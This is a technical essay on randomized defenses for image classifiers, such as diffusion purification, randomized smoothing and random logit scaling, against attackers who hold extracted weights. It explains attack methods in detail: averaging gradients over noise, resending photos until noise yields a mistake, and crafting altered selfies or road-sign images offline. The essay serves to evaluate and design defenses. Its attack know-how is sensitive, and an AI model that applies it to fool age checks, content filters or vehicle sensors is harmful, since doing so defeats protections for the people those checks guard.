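Attestation doesn't cover where the selfie came from. Unless the camera feeds directly into the protected region, the owner can supply a file instead, such as the forged videos that Rescorla and colleagues describe. An attacker can use the extracted weights and their own random noise to alter a selfie on a laptop, then submit it to the real app. Attestation will correctly show that the approved code judged this selfie, but not that the attacker had already tested versions of it many times on the laptop.

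The protected region can also keep the weights secret if the phone decrypts them only there. But this doesn't help if someone has already copied the weights, or if the company ships the same model in a desktop version without a protected region.

The owner can also run the check, look at the signed answer and throw it away if they don't like it. The service should therefore count every random number it sends out as one attempt, whether or not a reply comes back.

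Protected regions often have little memory and no access to the graphics chip, so they are poorly suited to a purifier that runs a large network 100 times per photo. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from these regions by measuring a chip's timing or power use or by causing it to make errors, and a device's owner has unlimited physical access to it.

### Random values from a server

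The service can send the seed instead of relying on the phone to draw the noise. How much protection the noise gives then depends on the order of the messages. If the seed arrives before the phone's owner has settled on a selfie, they can build an adversarial example for exactly that noise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, that is the difference between 47.27% and 16.80%.

To prevent this, the phone has to commit to the selfie first. It combines the selfie with a secret random value and sends the service a hash of the result, a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. The service sends the seed only after it receives the hash. The phone then generates the noise, runs the model and returns the answer. The service learns practically nothing about the selfie from the hash, but if the owner swaps in a different one, the service can detect it by checking later.

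This stops the owner from choosing a convenient seed or changing the selfie after seeing the noise, but not from returning "adult" whatever the model answered. The service could ask for the selfie and rerun the model, but then the selfie would leave the phone. Rerunning can also cause disputes with honest users, because chips round numbers slightly differently, which can flip a borderline answer. A cryptographic proof that the phone ran the right network on the right selfie would avoid sending the selfie, but producing one takes far more computing than running the network.

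A protected region is the more practical way to secure the answer. If it is combined with a server's seed, the service doesn't have to trust the phone's random number generator, which could be weak or rigged.

The attacker can still average over seeds on their own computer and then commit to the selfie this produces. If the attack fails with the service's seed, they can abandon the check and start again, so the service has to count each hash as an attempt. Every check also needs a connection, so the method can't be used in apps that have to work offline.

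### Physical noise in the chip

Noise can come from the hardware instead of a seed. Heat makes the signals in electronic circuits fluctuate, and some experimental chips do a network's calculations inside analog memory, where reading the same stored weight twice gives slightly different values. The owner of such a chip has no seed to copy and can't calculate the next random value.

That protection lasts only while the model runs on the noisy circuit. If the chip only supplies random numbers to ordinary software, an owner who controls the software can replace them with constants. Even when the calculation is noisy, the answer passes to software that the owner may control. A remote service can't distinguish a real answer from a fake one unless the chip signs its answers.

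The owner may also be able to influence the noise, since temperature and supply voltage affect how much a circuit fluctuates. Some of the variation between chips comes from manufacturing and stays the same from run to run. The owner can measure that part once and reuse the measurement, so a developer should count only the variation that changes with each run as fresh randomness.

An attacker can practice the attack off the device by loading the extracted weights onto an ordinary computer and imitating the chip's noise. They run the same photo through the chip many times, record how much the results vary and add similar noise in software. If the imitation is imperfect, some attacks may fail on the real chip, but the attacker has that chip and can test each altered photo on it as often as they like before sending any to the service.

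## When the target is another person's device or a server

An attacker who has the extracted weights and targets someone else's phone or a server has to choose an altered photo before the target draws its noise. If the target's seed is fresh and unpredictable, the best they can do is test altered photos on their own copy until they find one that works on most draws. If the target's weights also differ from the leaked ones, the attacker has a second unknown.

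### Averaging over the noise

The attacker wants the x′ with the highest E_r[W(x′, r)], the share of draws r on which the altered photo x′ fools the model. They can't follow a gradient of W, because it jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between. They use a loss ℓ(x′, r) instead, a number that rises smoothly as the model's score for the right class falls. The objective becomes

maximize E_r[ℓ(x′, r)] over all x′ within ε of x.

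Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this EOT objective to attack randomized defenses. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw the noise n times, compute one gradient per draw and take the mean:

ĝ = (1/n) × [∇ℓ(x′, r₁) + … + ∇ℓ(x′, r_n)].

The attacker changes the photo slightly in the direction of ĝ, draws new noise and repeats.

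The mean ĝ is an estimate of the true average gradient. If the gradient from a single draw has a typical error of s, the mean of n independent draws has a variance of s²/n and a typical error of s/√n, because the errors partly cancel. Averaging four draws halves the error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

Many attacks use only the sign of the gradient, which shows whether to brighten or darken a pixel. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, the average of ten draws 74% and the average of a hundred 98%. Even 58% is useful across thousands of pixels. If the attacker draws new noise at every step, errors from one step also partly cancel those from the next.

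A high average loss doesn't guarantee that the photo fools the model on most draws. A photo that produces very confident mistakes on a third of draws can have a higher average loss than one that produces narrow mistakes on two thirds. To learn how often a photo fools the model, an attacker or a tester has to run it on fresh draws and count the mistakes.

### What the averaging costs

An attack with 20 steps and one draw per step takes 20 gradient computations. With 10 draws per step, it takes 200. If each computation takes 50 milliseconds on a laptop, the attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

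The attacker tests photos on their own hardware, so the defender doesn't see the tests. The victim's phone receives one picture, and the server receives one upload. Limits on the number of attempts apply only after the attacker has a photo that worked in testing.

Attacking a defense like DiffPure takes more computation. The seven-day ImageNet test by Liu and colleagues used 4,000 gradients per photo, which took about 80 minutes on a single graphics card. An attacker may need only one photo, though, rather than the many that researchers need to measure robust accuracy.

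Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This rule makes sense for a model whose weights have leaked, because the attacker has no deadline.

### Random resizing and padding

One early defense assumed that averaging would take too much computation. According to Athalye and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2018) resized each 299 × 299 pixel photo at random to between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then placed it at random inside a border of zeros to bring it to 331 × 331. The possible sizes and positions give 12,528 versions of each photo.

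Xie and colleagues tested three attacks. The first ignored the defense, the second assumed one fixed version of it, and the third targeted a small, fixed set of versions together. The third was the strongest, cutting accuracy to 32.8% on photos the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of versions as "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge.

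An attacker can sample from the 12,528 versions instead of covering them all, because the error s/√n depends on the number of draws (n) and how much the gradients vary (s), not on how many versions exist. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Even covering every version at every step of a 20-step attack would take only about 250,000 gradients, which is slow but possible.

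Athalye and colleagues sampled new random versions at each step and cut the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 256. They picked a random wrong class for each photo, and the attack made the network answer with that class every time. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all 10 runs. A photo that fools the model on 75% of draws would pass that test only about 6% of the time, so the random versions had almost no effect on the outcome.

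Xie and colleagues' own attack was weaker because it used the same few versions at every step. The changes it found worked for those versions but often failed on others. An evaluation that reuses a few fixed draws can therefore make a defense look much stronger than it is.

Two other defenses from the same conference failed similarly. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's internal values at random in each run. Its developers had tested it with a single step along the gradient, which doesn't work well when the gradient comes from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, using 10 draws for each, and reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

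The other defense transformed the photo before classification, for example by cropping and rescaling it at random. Its developers had attributed their results to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Averaging was enough to defeat cropping and rescaling. For transformations that also had no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues combined averaging with an approximate gradient and again reduced accuracy to 0%.

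### DiffPure with one draw and with ten

Diffusion-based purification has held up better. Liu and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10, along with a purifier of the same design but with a smaller denoising network. They ran the known-noise tests in the previous section on the smaller purifier. The attacker could change each color value by up to 8 out of 255 and knew all the weights, but not the random noise drawn.

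| Attack | Gradients per photo | DiffPure | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 89.26% | 85.94% |
| 20 steps, 1 draw each | 20 | 69.04% | 60.25% |
| 20 steps, 10 draws each | 200 | 55.96% | 47.27% |
| 200 steps, 20 draws each | 4,000 | 48.93% | 41.02% |

Going from one draw to ten lowered robust accuracy by 13 points for both purifiers. The heaviest attack used 20 times as much computation as the ten-draw attack and lowered robust accuracy by another 6 or 7 points. Liu and colleagues increased the steps and the draws together, so some of this drop must come from the extra steps.

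The same pattern appears on ImageNet, which has larger photos. A purified classifier got 80.31% of unaltered photos right. Against attacks limited to changes of up to 4 out of 255, its accuracy was 46.92% when the attack used 20 steps with 10 draws and 35.31% when it used 200 steps with 20 draws.

Later evaluations are not always stronger. Liu and Wei's 2025 evaluation found 59.3% on CIFAR-10, well above the 48.93% in the table. Their set-up differs somewhat, but a developer who has to pick one number should use the lowest that a competent attack has produced. Each number is an upper limit on the true robustness, because a better attack can only lower it.

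A robust accuracy of 48.93% is an average over photos from a standard collection, and a particular attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower. An attacker who needs to get one specific photo past the model may find that it can't be done, while one who has several suitable photos can try them all on their own copy and send only one that works. If each photo independently had a 51% chance of being vulnerable, an attacker with three photos would have at least one vulnerable photo 88% of the time.

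### Why extra draws help less and less

The drop in DiffPure's robustness slows as the attacker averages over more draws, even though the error of the average keeps shrinking. This is because, with enough draws, the attacker knows the average gradient almost exactly, but the change that works best on average can still work poorly for the particular draw that the victim's phone makes.

A simple calculation shows how large this second disadvantage can be. Treat the best change for each draw as an arrow of length 1, and suppose the arrows for any two draws have correlation c. The sum of n arrows has a squared length of n + n(n − 1)c, and its dot product with the arrow for a new draw is nc. Dividing gives the correlation between the attacker's averaged change and the best change for the victim's draw:

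ρ(n) = c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

As n grows, ρ(n) levels off at √c. With the 0.08 that Liu and Wei found for DiffPure, the formula gives:

| Draws averaged | Correlation with the best change for the victim's draw, if c = 0.08 | The same, if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.28 | 0.95 |

An attacker who knew the draw would have a correlation of 1, but with c = 0.08, no amount of averaging gets close to that. Liu and Wei measured 0.17 for their averaging attack, a little below what the formula gives for a similar number of draws. Real attacks take many steps, and the arrows shift from one to the next, so the formula is only a rough guide.

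With c = 0.9, an attacker learns nearly everything from a single draw. Random resizing and padding probably belongs near this end, since the network sees almost the same photo each time, shifted by a few pixels. This would explain why its accuracy fell to 0.0% while DiffPure kept about half its accuracy. The number of possible draws therefore matters far less to a developer than how much the best attack changes from one draw to the next.

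Liu and colleagues have direct evidence about DiffPure. As they averaged over more draws, the attack direction moved closer to the best direction for a known draw and robust accuracy fell, but both trends slowed. In another experiment, they limited the noise to 128 known settings and let the attacker average over all of them. The resulting change to the photo still raised the classifier's loss much less than a change built for a single known setting. They conclude that no single direction works well against every draw. This experiment used only 128 photos and single-step attacks, and it measured loss instead of accuracy.

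A developer can try to lower c by adding more randomness, as Liu and colleagues did with an extra random stage in the denoising. In preliminary tests, robust accuracy against averaging attacks rose, and accuracy on unaltered photos fell slightly.

### What randomization forces on a remote attacker

The best argument for randomization against an attacker who has the weights is that it makes them work harder for a worse result. Sharad and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet photos by assigning each a random wrong class and counting the steps an attack needed before the model gave that class a high probability. The attacks used the full weights and full knowledge of each defense.

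| Defense | Steps until the wrong class averages 60% |
|---|---|
| Random cropping and rescaling | 20 to 50, depending on the crop size |
| Plain noise, δ = 0.1 | 35 |
| Plain noise, δ = 0.2 | 100 |
| Noise followed by rounding the colors, δ = 0.1 | 45 |
| Noise followed by rounding the colors, δ = 0.2 | 140 |

Against defenses without randomness, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to reach 80%. With noise, the attacker also had to change the photo more. Changes below 0.02 on the researchers' scale produced confident mistakes without randomness, but the changes had to exceed 0.025 at δ = 0.1 and 0.035 at δ = 0.2.

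The extra steps are a weak defense once the attacker has the weights. Going from 20 steps to 140 takes seven times the computation, on a machine the defender never sees. Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomization might be good enough when the attacker has to produce the altered photo in real time. This could apply to a live camera feed, where the attacker can't know the exact picture in advance, but it doesn't apply to a picture prepared at home and sent later.

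The need for larger changes is a more lasting obstacle, because more computing power doesn't remove it when the best attack differs between random draws. How much this helps the defender depends on whether something limits how much the attacker can change. Someone who wants an explicit picture shown unblurred must keep it recognizable but can visibly alter it. An attacker who has to get past both a model and a human reviewer can change less.

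Randomness may also make an attack less reliable. In Sharad and colleagues' tests, this effect faded as the attack took more steps, and the probability of the wrong class approached 100% for every defense. They conclude that none of these defenses can deter an attacker with full knowledge. The effect lasts longer with DiffPure because, under a tight limit on changes to the photo, the attacker can't find a version that works for nearly all random draws.

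An attacker can also estimate an altered photo's success rate before sending it. Running the photo 1,000 times on their own copy of the model gives an estimate accurate to within about 3 percentage points. They can then send a photo that works 95% of the time, and either replace one that works 30% of the time or accept the risk. The noise can still make the real attempt fail, but the attacker knows roughly how likely that is, which the defender usually doesn't.

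### Defenses against attackers who can only send queries

Developers often see much better results reported for another kind of randomized defense, which assumes that the model runs only on a server and that the attacker can send photos and read the scores but doesn't have the weights. The attacker then has to estimate the gradient, or a substitute for it, from the scores alone.

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from queries is to raise one input value slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the two scores. This takes two queries for every input value (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019, *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*). A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. Practical attacks save queries by estimating only part of the gradient at each step.

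Khan and colleagues add random noise to the scores the server returns. Even a little noise is a problem for this attacker, because the method divides the difference between two scores by a very small number. Suppose the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the attacker moves an input value up and down by 0.001. The noise in the estimated gradient then has a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √2 / 0.002, or 7. If the true gradient is around 0.1, the attacker has to repeat each query about 5,000 times to reduce the error to that size. Doing this for all 3,072 input values takes about 31 million queries.

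In Khan and colleagues' experiments, this defense substantially reduced the success of a well-known query attack, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. But an attacker with the model's weights overcame the defense by averaging over a small number of samples.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) describes a defense of this kind. Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. For each query, the server draws a random factor m, for example between 0.5 and 1,000, and multiplies all the logits by it before returning the scores.

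This changes the reported confidence. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, their ratio is 1.5, and after scaling it is 1.5^m. With m = 0.5 the server reports about 55% and 45%, and with m = 10 it reports about 98% and 2%. The order of the classes never changes, so the defense does not reduce accuracy.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested random scaling against Square, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the score of the right class. A small scaling factor m can make a useless change look like a big improvement. The attack keeps that change, and later changes then have trouble beating its falsely low score. Square succeeded on 100% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos without a defense, and on 43% with scaling between 0.5 and 1,000.

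The attacker can then send each photo several times and average the answers. The table gives the attack's success rate for three ranges of m and for four versions of earlier defenses that add noise to the input, the output or the network's internal values.

| Answers averaged per candidate photo | Random Logit Scaling | Earlier randomized defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40% | 57–59% |
| 5 | 41–51% | 66–77% |
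| 10 | 43–55% | 70–83% |
| 100 | 72–74% | 84–85% |

Random Logit Scaling did better than the earlier defenses in every row, but most of its advantage over an undefended model had disappeared at 100 answers per candidate. The first three rows cover 2,000 photos and the last covers 1,000. The 100-answer attack may also have had too few steps, because Dashtbani and colleagues limited their evaluations to 10,000 queries, which allows only 100 candidates at 100 queries each. An attacker with a larger budget might do better.

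Dashtbani and colleagues also argue that the defense gives real robustness rather than just delaying the attack, because raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square's success by only a few points. The averaging results are a better guide to robustness, because the larger budget gave the attacker more steps without averaging, and an attack stuck on a falsely low score gains little from extra steps.

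There may be a better attack than averaging on this defense too. The defense multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the ratios between the logit gaps stay the same. Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive test doesn't use these ratios, so the success rates in the table could be too low. They acknowledge that the defense does little against attacks that use only the predicted class, although those attacks usually need many more queries.

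Work on query-only defenses is moving away from randomness. In October 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues argued in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attackers can average away random changes to the output, and listed Random Logit Scaling among the defenses with this weakness. AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh co-wrote both this paper and the one on Random Logit Scaling. The new defense deliberately uses no random numbers. It adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one, without changing the top class.

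### Why a copy of the weights makes queries unnecessary

An attacker with an exact copy of the server's weights can compute the gradient directly, in roughly the time it takes to run the network a few times, instead of estimating it from thousands of the server's noisy scores. Sharad and colleagues make the same point in their formal model of attacks, where querying the classifier gives no extra power to an attacker who knows everything about it, because they can run it themselves.

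The factor m in Random Logit Scaling never changes which class comes first, so any altered photo that fools the plain network also fools the defended server, whatever m the server draws. The attacker can remove the scaling from their own copy, attack the network underneath without averaging, and send the result once. The defense adds nothing to the network's robustness in this case. The same is true of Javeri and colleagues' defense, since it also keeps the top class.

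Noise on the input or inside the network can change the predicted class, so the attacker still has some uncertainty. They can reduce it offline by averaging over the noise, as they would for a randomized model on a phone. A server operator can look for the many slightly different versions of one photo that a query attack sends, but an attacker with the weights may send a single photo that looks like any other upload.

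A defense that works only against query attacks can still be worthwhile for a model that exists only on the server. If the company also ships the same weights in a phone app, the server may face attackers who have extracted them, and the published success rates for query attacks don't apply to those attackers.

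## Choosing how often the noise is redrawn

An attacker with extracted weights can find out in advance that an altered photo fools the model on, say, 5% of draws. What that 5% is worth depends on how often the target redraws its noise. The developer has four main options:

- **Fresh noise on every run.** The software draws a new seed each time, so the same photo can get different answers.
- **Noise fixed for each input.** The software computes the seed from the photo, ideally together with a secret key. The same photo always gets the same noise, and a different photo gets different noise.
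- **Noise fixed for each device.** Each phone draws its noise once, at installation, and adds it to every photo.
- **Noise fixed for everyone.** The developer draws the noise once and ships it in every copy of the app.

### Sending the same photo again

Drawing fresh noise for every query gives a persistent attacker a new chance each time they send the same photo, so it is less safe than it sounds. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

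If a model gets a photo right with probability p on each run and the draws are independent, it gets the photo right N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 0.95, the attacker's chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 5% after one try, 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% after 20 tries and 99.4% after 100.

If the developer draws the noise once and keeps it secret, the photo has a 5% chance of working on the first try, and resending it doesn't help because a deterministic model repeats its first answer. Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomized model is always more vulnerable to an attacker who can resend a photo than its deterministic version is. This is true on average but not for every photo, because the developer may have kept a draw on which the photo works, and then it works every time.

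Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each test photo, shuffled the answers, split them into groups of n and took the most common answer in each group. With n = 100, as in the original smoothing work, each photo produced 1,000 majority answers, and the share that were wrong gave the attacker's chance of success per try. The deterministic version reused the same noise for every prediction, so it had only one majority answer per photo.

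For every n, including 100, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed flat as the number of tries grew, while the randomized version's fell below it. The attacker resubmitted unaltered test photos until the noise produced a mistake, so fresh noise gives an attacker a way to cause errors without building an adversarial example.

Voting limits the problem to photos where the vote is close. If the network gets 80% of a photo's noisy copies right, a majority of 101 copies is almost never wrong. If it gets 60% right, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, and an attacker who submits the photo 100 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with the weights can alter a photo to make the vote close, without having to find a change that wins it.

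In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how retries affect DiffPure, also on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 59.6% against an attacker with one try and 41.7% against one with ten. If every photo had the same 59.6% chance of surviving each try, ten tries would have cut robust accuracy to under 1%. The real drop was smaller because only 46.3% of the altered photos worked on some draws and failed on others. The rest worked on all draws or on none, so how often the noise changes doesn't matter for them. DiffPure's results on unaltered photos also varied between runs, with 90.98% right on an average run but only 76.56% right on all ten runs.

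A developer who can run the model ten times per photo should return the majority answer. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attacked DiffPure with more accurate gradients than earlier work had used. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when one wrong answer in ten runs counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% when the defense returned the majority answer of ten runs. The test covered 256 photos and counted one vote per photo, so an attacker who could resubmit photos to the voting defense would push its accuracy below 39.45%. The paper also tested smooth changes spread across neighboring pixels, limiting the visible difference instead of the change to each color value. These cut the voting defense's robust accuracy to about 3%, even with 128 runs per vote.

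### Sending one photo to many devices

If 10,000 phones each draw their own noise, an attacker's photo that fools the model on 5% of draws will fool about 500 of them, and almost always between 430 and 570. Whether the phones redraw their noise for each query or keep one draw matters only if the attacker sends the photo again. After 20 sendings, the photo will have fooled about 6,400 phones at least once if they redraw the noise each time. If each phone keeps its noise, the photo fools the same 500 or so phones every time.

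If all phones share one random draw, the photo fools either every phone or none. An attacker who couldn't know the draw would still fool 500 phones on average, with a 5% chance of fooling all 10,000 and a 95% chance of fooling none. But the copy that the attacker extracted from their own phone contains the shared draw, so they can test photos on that copy until one works, then send it to everyone.

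| Noise | One photo sent 20 times to one target | One photo sent once to 10,000 phones | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh on every run | 64% chance of success | About 500 fooled | Resending the photo |
| Fixed for each input, with a secret key on each phone | 5% | About 500 | Small edits, each of which brings new noise |
| Fixed for each device | 5% | About 500 | Learning that phone's noise, or sending different altered photos |
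| Fixed for everyone | 0% or 100%, and the attacker can check which | None or all | A copy of the app |

### Lockouts, rate limits and the cost of failing

The 64% and 99.4% figures apply only if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of getting in when a service locks the account after three failures, and a 40% chance when it allows ten. Wang and colleagues chose ten tries with logins in mind, assuming the service would then block the attacker. As Kassis and colleagues point out, spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker can retry indefinitely.

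A rate limit only delays the attacker, who at one try a day reaches 20 tries in less than three weeks. A lockout does little if the attacker can open new accounts for free. If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker fails 19 times on average before succeeding. If each failure loses the attacker a $2 account, a success costs about $38. That would deter someone trying to get one joke picture past a filter, but not someone committing fraud.

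Services also miss some failed attempts. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads to a permanent block with probability b. The attacker continues after any try that ends in neither, so their chance of succeeding before a block is

s / (s + (1 − s) × b).

With s = 5%, this chance is 34% if the service blocks one failure in ten, 9.5% if it blocks half, and 5% if it blocks every failure, the same as with a secret draw that never changes. A strict lockout and fixed noise therefore protect equally well against an attacker who resends one photo. Unlike fixed noise, the lockout also works against an attacker who sends different photos.

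Limiting the number of tries also means the attacker needs a better photo. For a 90% chance of success overall, the photo must work on 90% of draws if they have one try, but only 21% if they have ten tries and 11% if they have 20. Finding the better photo may not be much harder, though. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested smoothing on 200 ImageNet photos and found that an 80% chance of success required only slightly larger changes. For a defense like this, a lockout stops attackers who rely on luck but does little against someone who can use the weights to test photos beforehand.

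### Whether attackers can learn fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers avoid randomness whenever possible. The main objection to this advice is that fixed noise may not stay secret. In their tests, fixing the seed made little or no difference except for DiffPure, which lost 21 points of robust accuracy. That is slightly more than the 18 points it lost to ten retries in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that a fixed draw the attacker knows can be worse than fresh noise with a limit on retries.

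An attacker who has the app's files can read a random draw stored in them or compute one that depends only on the input. *MemGuard* (2019) describes a defense against a different attack, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The defense sometimes adds noise to the scores the model returns. To stop attackers from comparing repeated answers, it seeds the random number generator with a hash of the input, so the same input always gets the same answer. The paper accepts that an attacker can compute the random number, because a single answer still doesn't show whether the scores are the true ones.

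The same design would fail badly in a photo classifier. The attacker could compute the noise each candidate photo would receive and search for one that fools the classifier with that noise. If each candidate has a 5% chance of working, the attacker needs about 20 on average. The successful photo will then work on the first try on every device that uses the same rule.

A secret key can keep an attacker from computing the noise. LinkedIn used one when it added random noise to advertisers' statistics to protect its members' privacy. An advertiser could have asked the same question many times and averaged the answers, so LinkedIn seeded the noise with a hash of the question and a fixed secret, as *PriPeARL* (2018) describes. The same question then always gets the same noise, and advertisers who know the method still can't compute it. A classifier can do the same with the photo in place of the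 question, as long as the secret isn't in the files that the attacker extracted. A server can keep its key private. Each phone should generate its own key, so that an attacker who takes apart their own phone learns nothing about the noise on anyone else's.

An attacker may also infer the noise from a target's answers. If a server adds the same noise r to every photo, it is running a deterministic network, f(x + r), which the attacker can study with queries without averaging. A short seed makes this easier. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of them, so 32 well-chosen queries could be enough to identify it. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values for anyone to check. A victim's phone is harder to study this way than a server, because an attacker who sends it a picture usually doesn't find out how the phone classified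 it.

### Small edits to the photo

When the noise is fixed for each input, the attacker can change a single pixel to get new noise. If the photo still works on 5% of draws, trying 20 edited versions gives the attacker a 64% chance that at least one works.

*MemGuard* tries to prevent this by rounding the input before hashing it, so that slightly different inputs get the same noise. This works only for edits that don't cross a rounding boundary. Suppose the software rounds each 0 to 255 color value down to a multiple of 16. About one value in eight is then next to a boundary, and changing it by one changes the hash. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, so the attacker has roughly 380 invisible edits to choose from.

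Sharing noise among similar inputs can also help the attacker. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes a system that adds noise to database statistics, part of which stays the same whenever an analyst uses the same filter, so the analyst can't average it away. But if this were the only noise, an analyst could compare the answers to two nearly identical questions and learn about the few people covered by only one of them. Diffix-Birch therefore adds a second layer of noise that depends on which people each question covers. A classifier's developer faces a similar trade-off. Sharing noise among similar photos lets an attacker who sees the answers study the network around one photo as if it had no noise, but not sharing it gives the attacker another draw with every small edit.

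Neither version stops an attacker from sending new altered photos, which someone with the weights can produce in bulk. Lucas and colleagues' comparison covers only an attacker who resends the same input, so it overstates how much fixed noise would help against a more capable attacker.

Fixed noise also makes mistakes permanent. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defense against people who copy a model by training on its answers, accepts that some inputs will always get the wrong answer, and argues that this is arguably better than answers that change between queries. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* also gives consistency in critical decisions as a reason to remove randomness. An honest user who gets a wrong answer can take a new selfie to get new noise, but uploading the same file again will give the same answer.

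### The case for fresh noise on a server

Fresh noise can hinder attackers who see only a server's answers. Maho and colleagues tested three attacks that use only the predicted class, with up to 2,000 queries per photo. All three use a binary search to find the point between two photos where the answer changes. With fresh noise, the answer near that point varies from one query to the next, so the search often stops in the wrong place. Smoothing resisted all three attacks better with fewer noisy copies in the vote, because the answers were then less predictable.

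*PopSkipJump* (2021) describes an attack built for such classifiers, which makes more queries when the answers are noisier. Its results depended little on the type or amount of randomness. Maho and colleagues didn't include it in their tests. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects a server's scores from query attacks, rejects a randomized version of its own defense because an attacker can repeat one input until two different answers appear. The paper says this takes five queries on average if the two answers are equally likely. A direct count gives three, one for the first answer and an average of two more to see the other. Fresh noise gives little protection here with either count, and the number of queries doesn't matter to an attacker who has the weights and can rehearse without queries.

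### Rules for each remote target

On a victim's phone, the software should fix the noise for each input, using a long random key that the phone generates at installation and keeps in protected storage. A sender who resends a photo then gains nothing, and one who edits it does no better than they would against fresh noise. If the phone can't protect the key, fresh noise from the operating system's secure generator is better. The app should never use one draw for all phones. The phone can't count the attempts made on other phones, so the developer should also estimate how many users one widely sent photo would fool.

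A server that can lock people out, as in a login or an age check, should also fix the noise for each input. All its machines should use the same secret key. If 20 machines had different keys, an attacker could get 20 draws for one photo by sending it to each machine. The key shouldn't depend on the account either, or an attacker could get new draws by opening new accounts. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a similar rule, giving every analyst the same noise so that colluding analysts can't average their answers. LinkedIn's system also puts the date into the seed, because its data change over time. A classifier should leave the date out, or the attacker gets a new draw every day. The lockout should count all of a person's failed attempts, whichever photo they send.

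Some servers, such as spam filters and open upload forms, can't limit attempts. Storing the answer to each photo, or fixing its noise with a key, stops attackers from getting a new draw by resending the same photo. *bioETH-Beacon* (2026) suggests storing answers for a genetic database in which asking the same question 20 times gives a 72% chance of exposing the true count. But spammers can freely edit their messages to get new draws, so the developer should assume that they will see as many as they want. For these servers, a photo that fools the model on 5% of draws should count as a successful attack when the developer measures robust accuracy.

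## Giving each device or server its own version of the model

An attacker who rehearses on an extracted copy can average over the noise because the copy has the same weights as the target. A developer can remove that advantage with device variants, which are versions of the model whose weights differ from device to device, or at least between device and server.

Developers can make different versions of a model with ordinary training. Two networks that start from different random weights and process the same training photos in a different order end up about equally accurate, but with different weights. If one phone runs the first network and another runs the second, an adversarial example built on one network may fail on the other.

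Each variant's randomness is fixed during training, much like noise that a phone draws once at installation and keeps. Variants don't protect against a phone's owner who wants to fool the model on that phone, because the owner can extract that exact network. They can help only when the attacker's target is someone else's device or a server.

Even then, the attacker can train more variants on their own computer and look for an input that fools most of them. This again averages over the noise, but each draw now requires a training run.

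### What memory layouts and model variants have in common

Operating systems have long protected programs in a similar way. Each time a program starts, memory-layout randomization puts its code, libraries and data at different addresses. An attacker who exploits a bug often needs the exact address of a piece of code, and using an address that works on their own computer will usually crash the program on another. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, list this technique alongside secret-key cryptography as a defense that relies on a few small secrets.

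One leaked address can reveal much of the layout, because the system usually moves a library as a single block. Suppose an attacker knows from their own copy of a library that a certain function is 120,000 bytes from the start. If the victim's program leaks that function's address as 7,120,000, the library starts at 7,000,000, and the attacker can locate everything else in it. But the leak reveals little about other computers, and the layout normally changes after a restart.

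Like a leaked memory address, an extracted variant gives away everything about one device, but it is more useful for attacking the others. Networks trained for the same task make related mistakes, so a photo that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the next. A single altered photo may fool most variants, whereas no single address works in most memory layouts. A failed attempt is also less risky for the attacker, because a wrong address tends to crash the program, while a photo that doesn't work is one the model classifies correctly.

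### Cars that train their own networks

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a defense in which each device makes its own variants of the model. A moving target defense keeps changing whatever an attacker needs to know. The paper's main example is a car whose camera reads road signs. If all the cars have the same factory network, an attacker can buy one, extract the network and design road-sign stickers that fool every car.

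Song and colleagues assume the attacker has the factory network and its training data, and knows how the defense works and how its random numbers are distributed. The attacker doesn't know which numbers a particular car drew and can't break into that car's computer. Song and colleagues leave out attackers with physical access to the car, because such attackers could do more direct damage.

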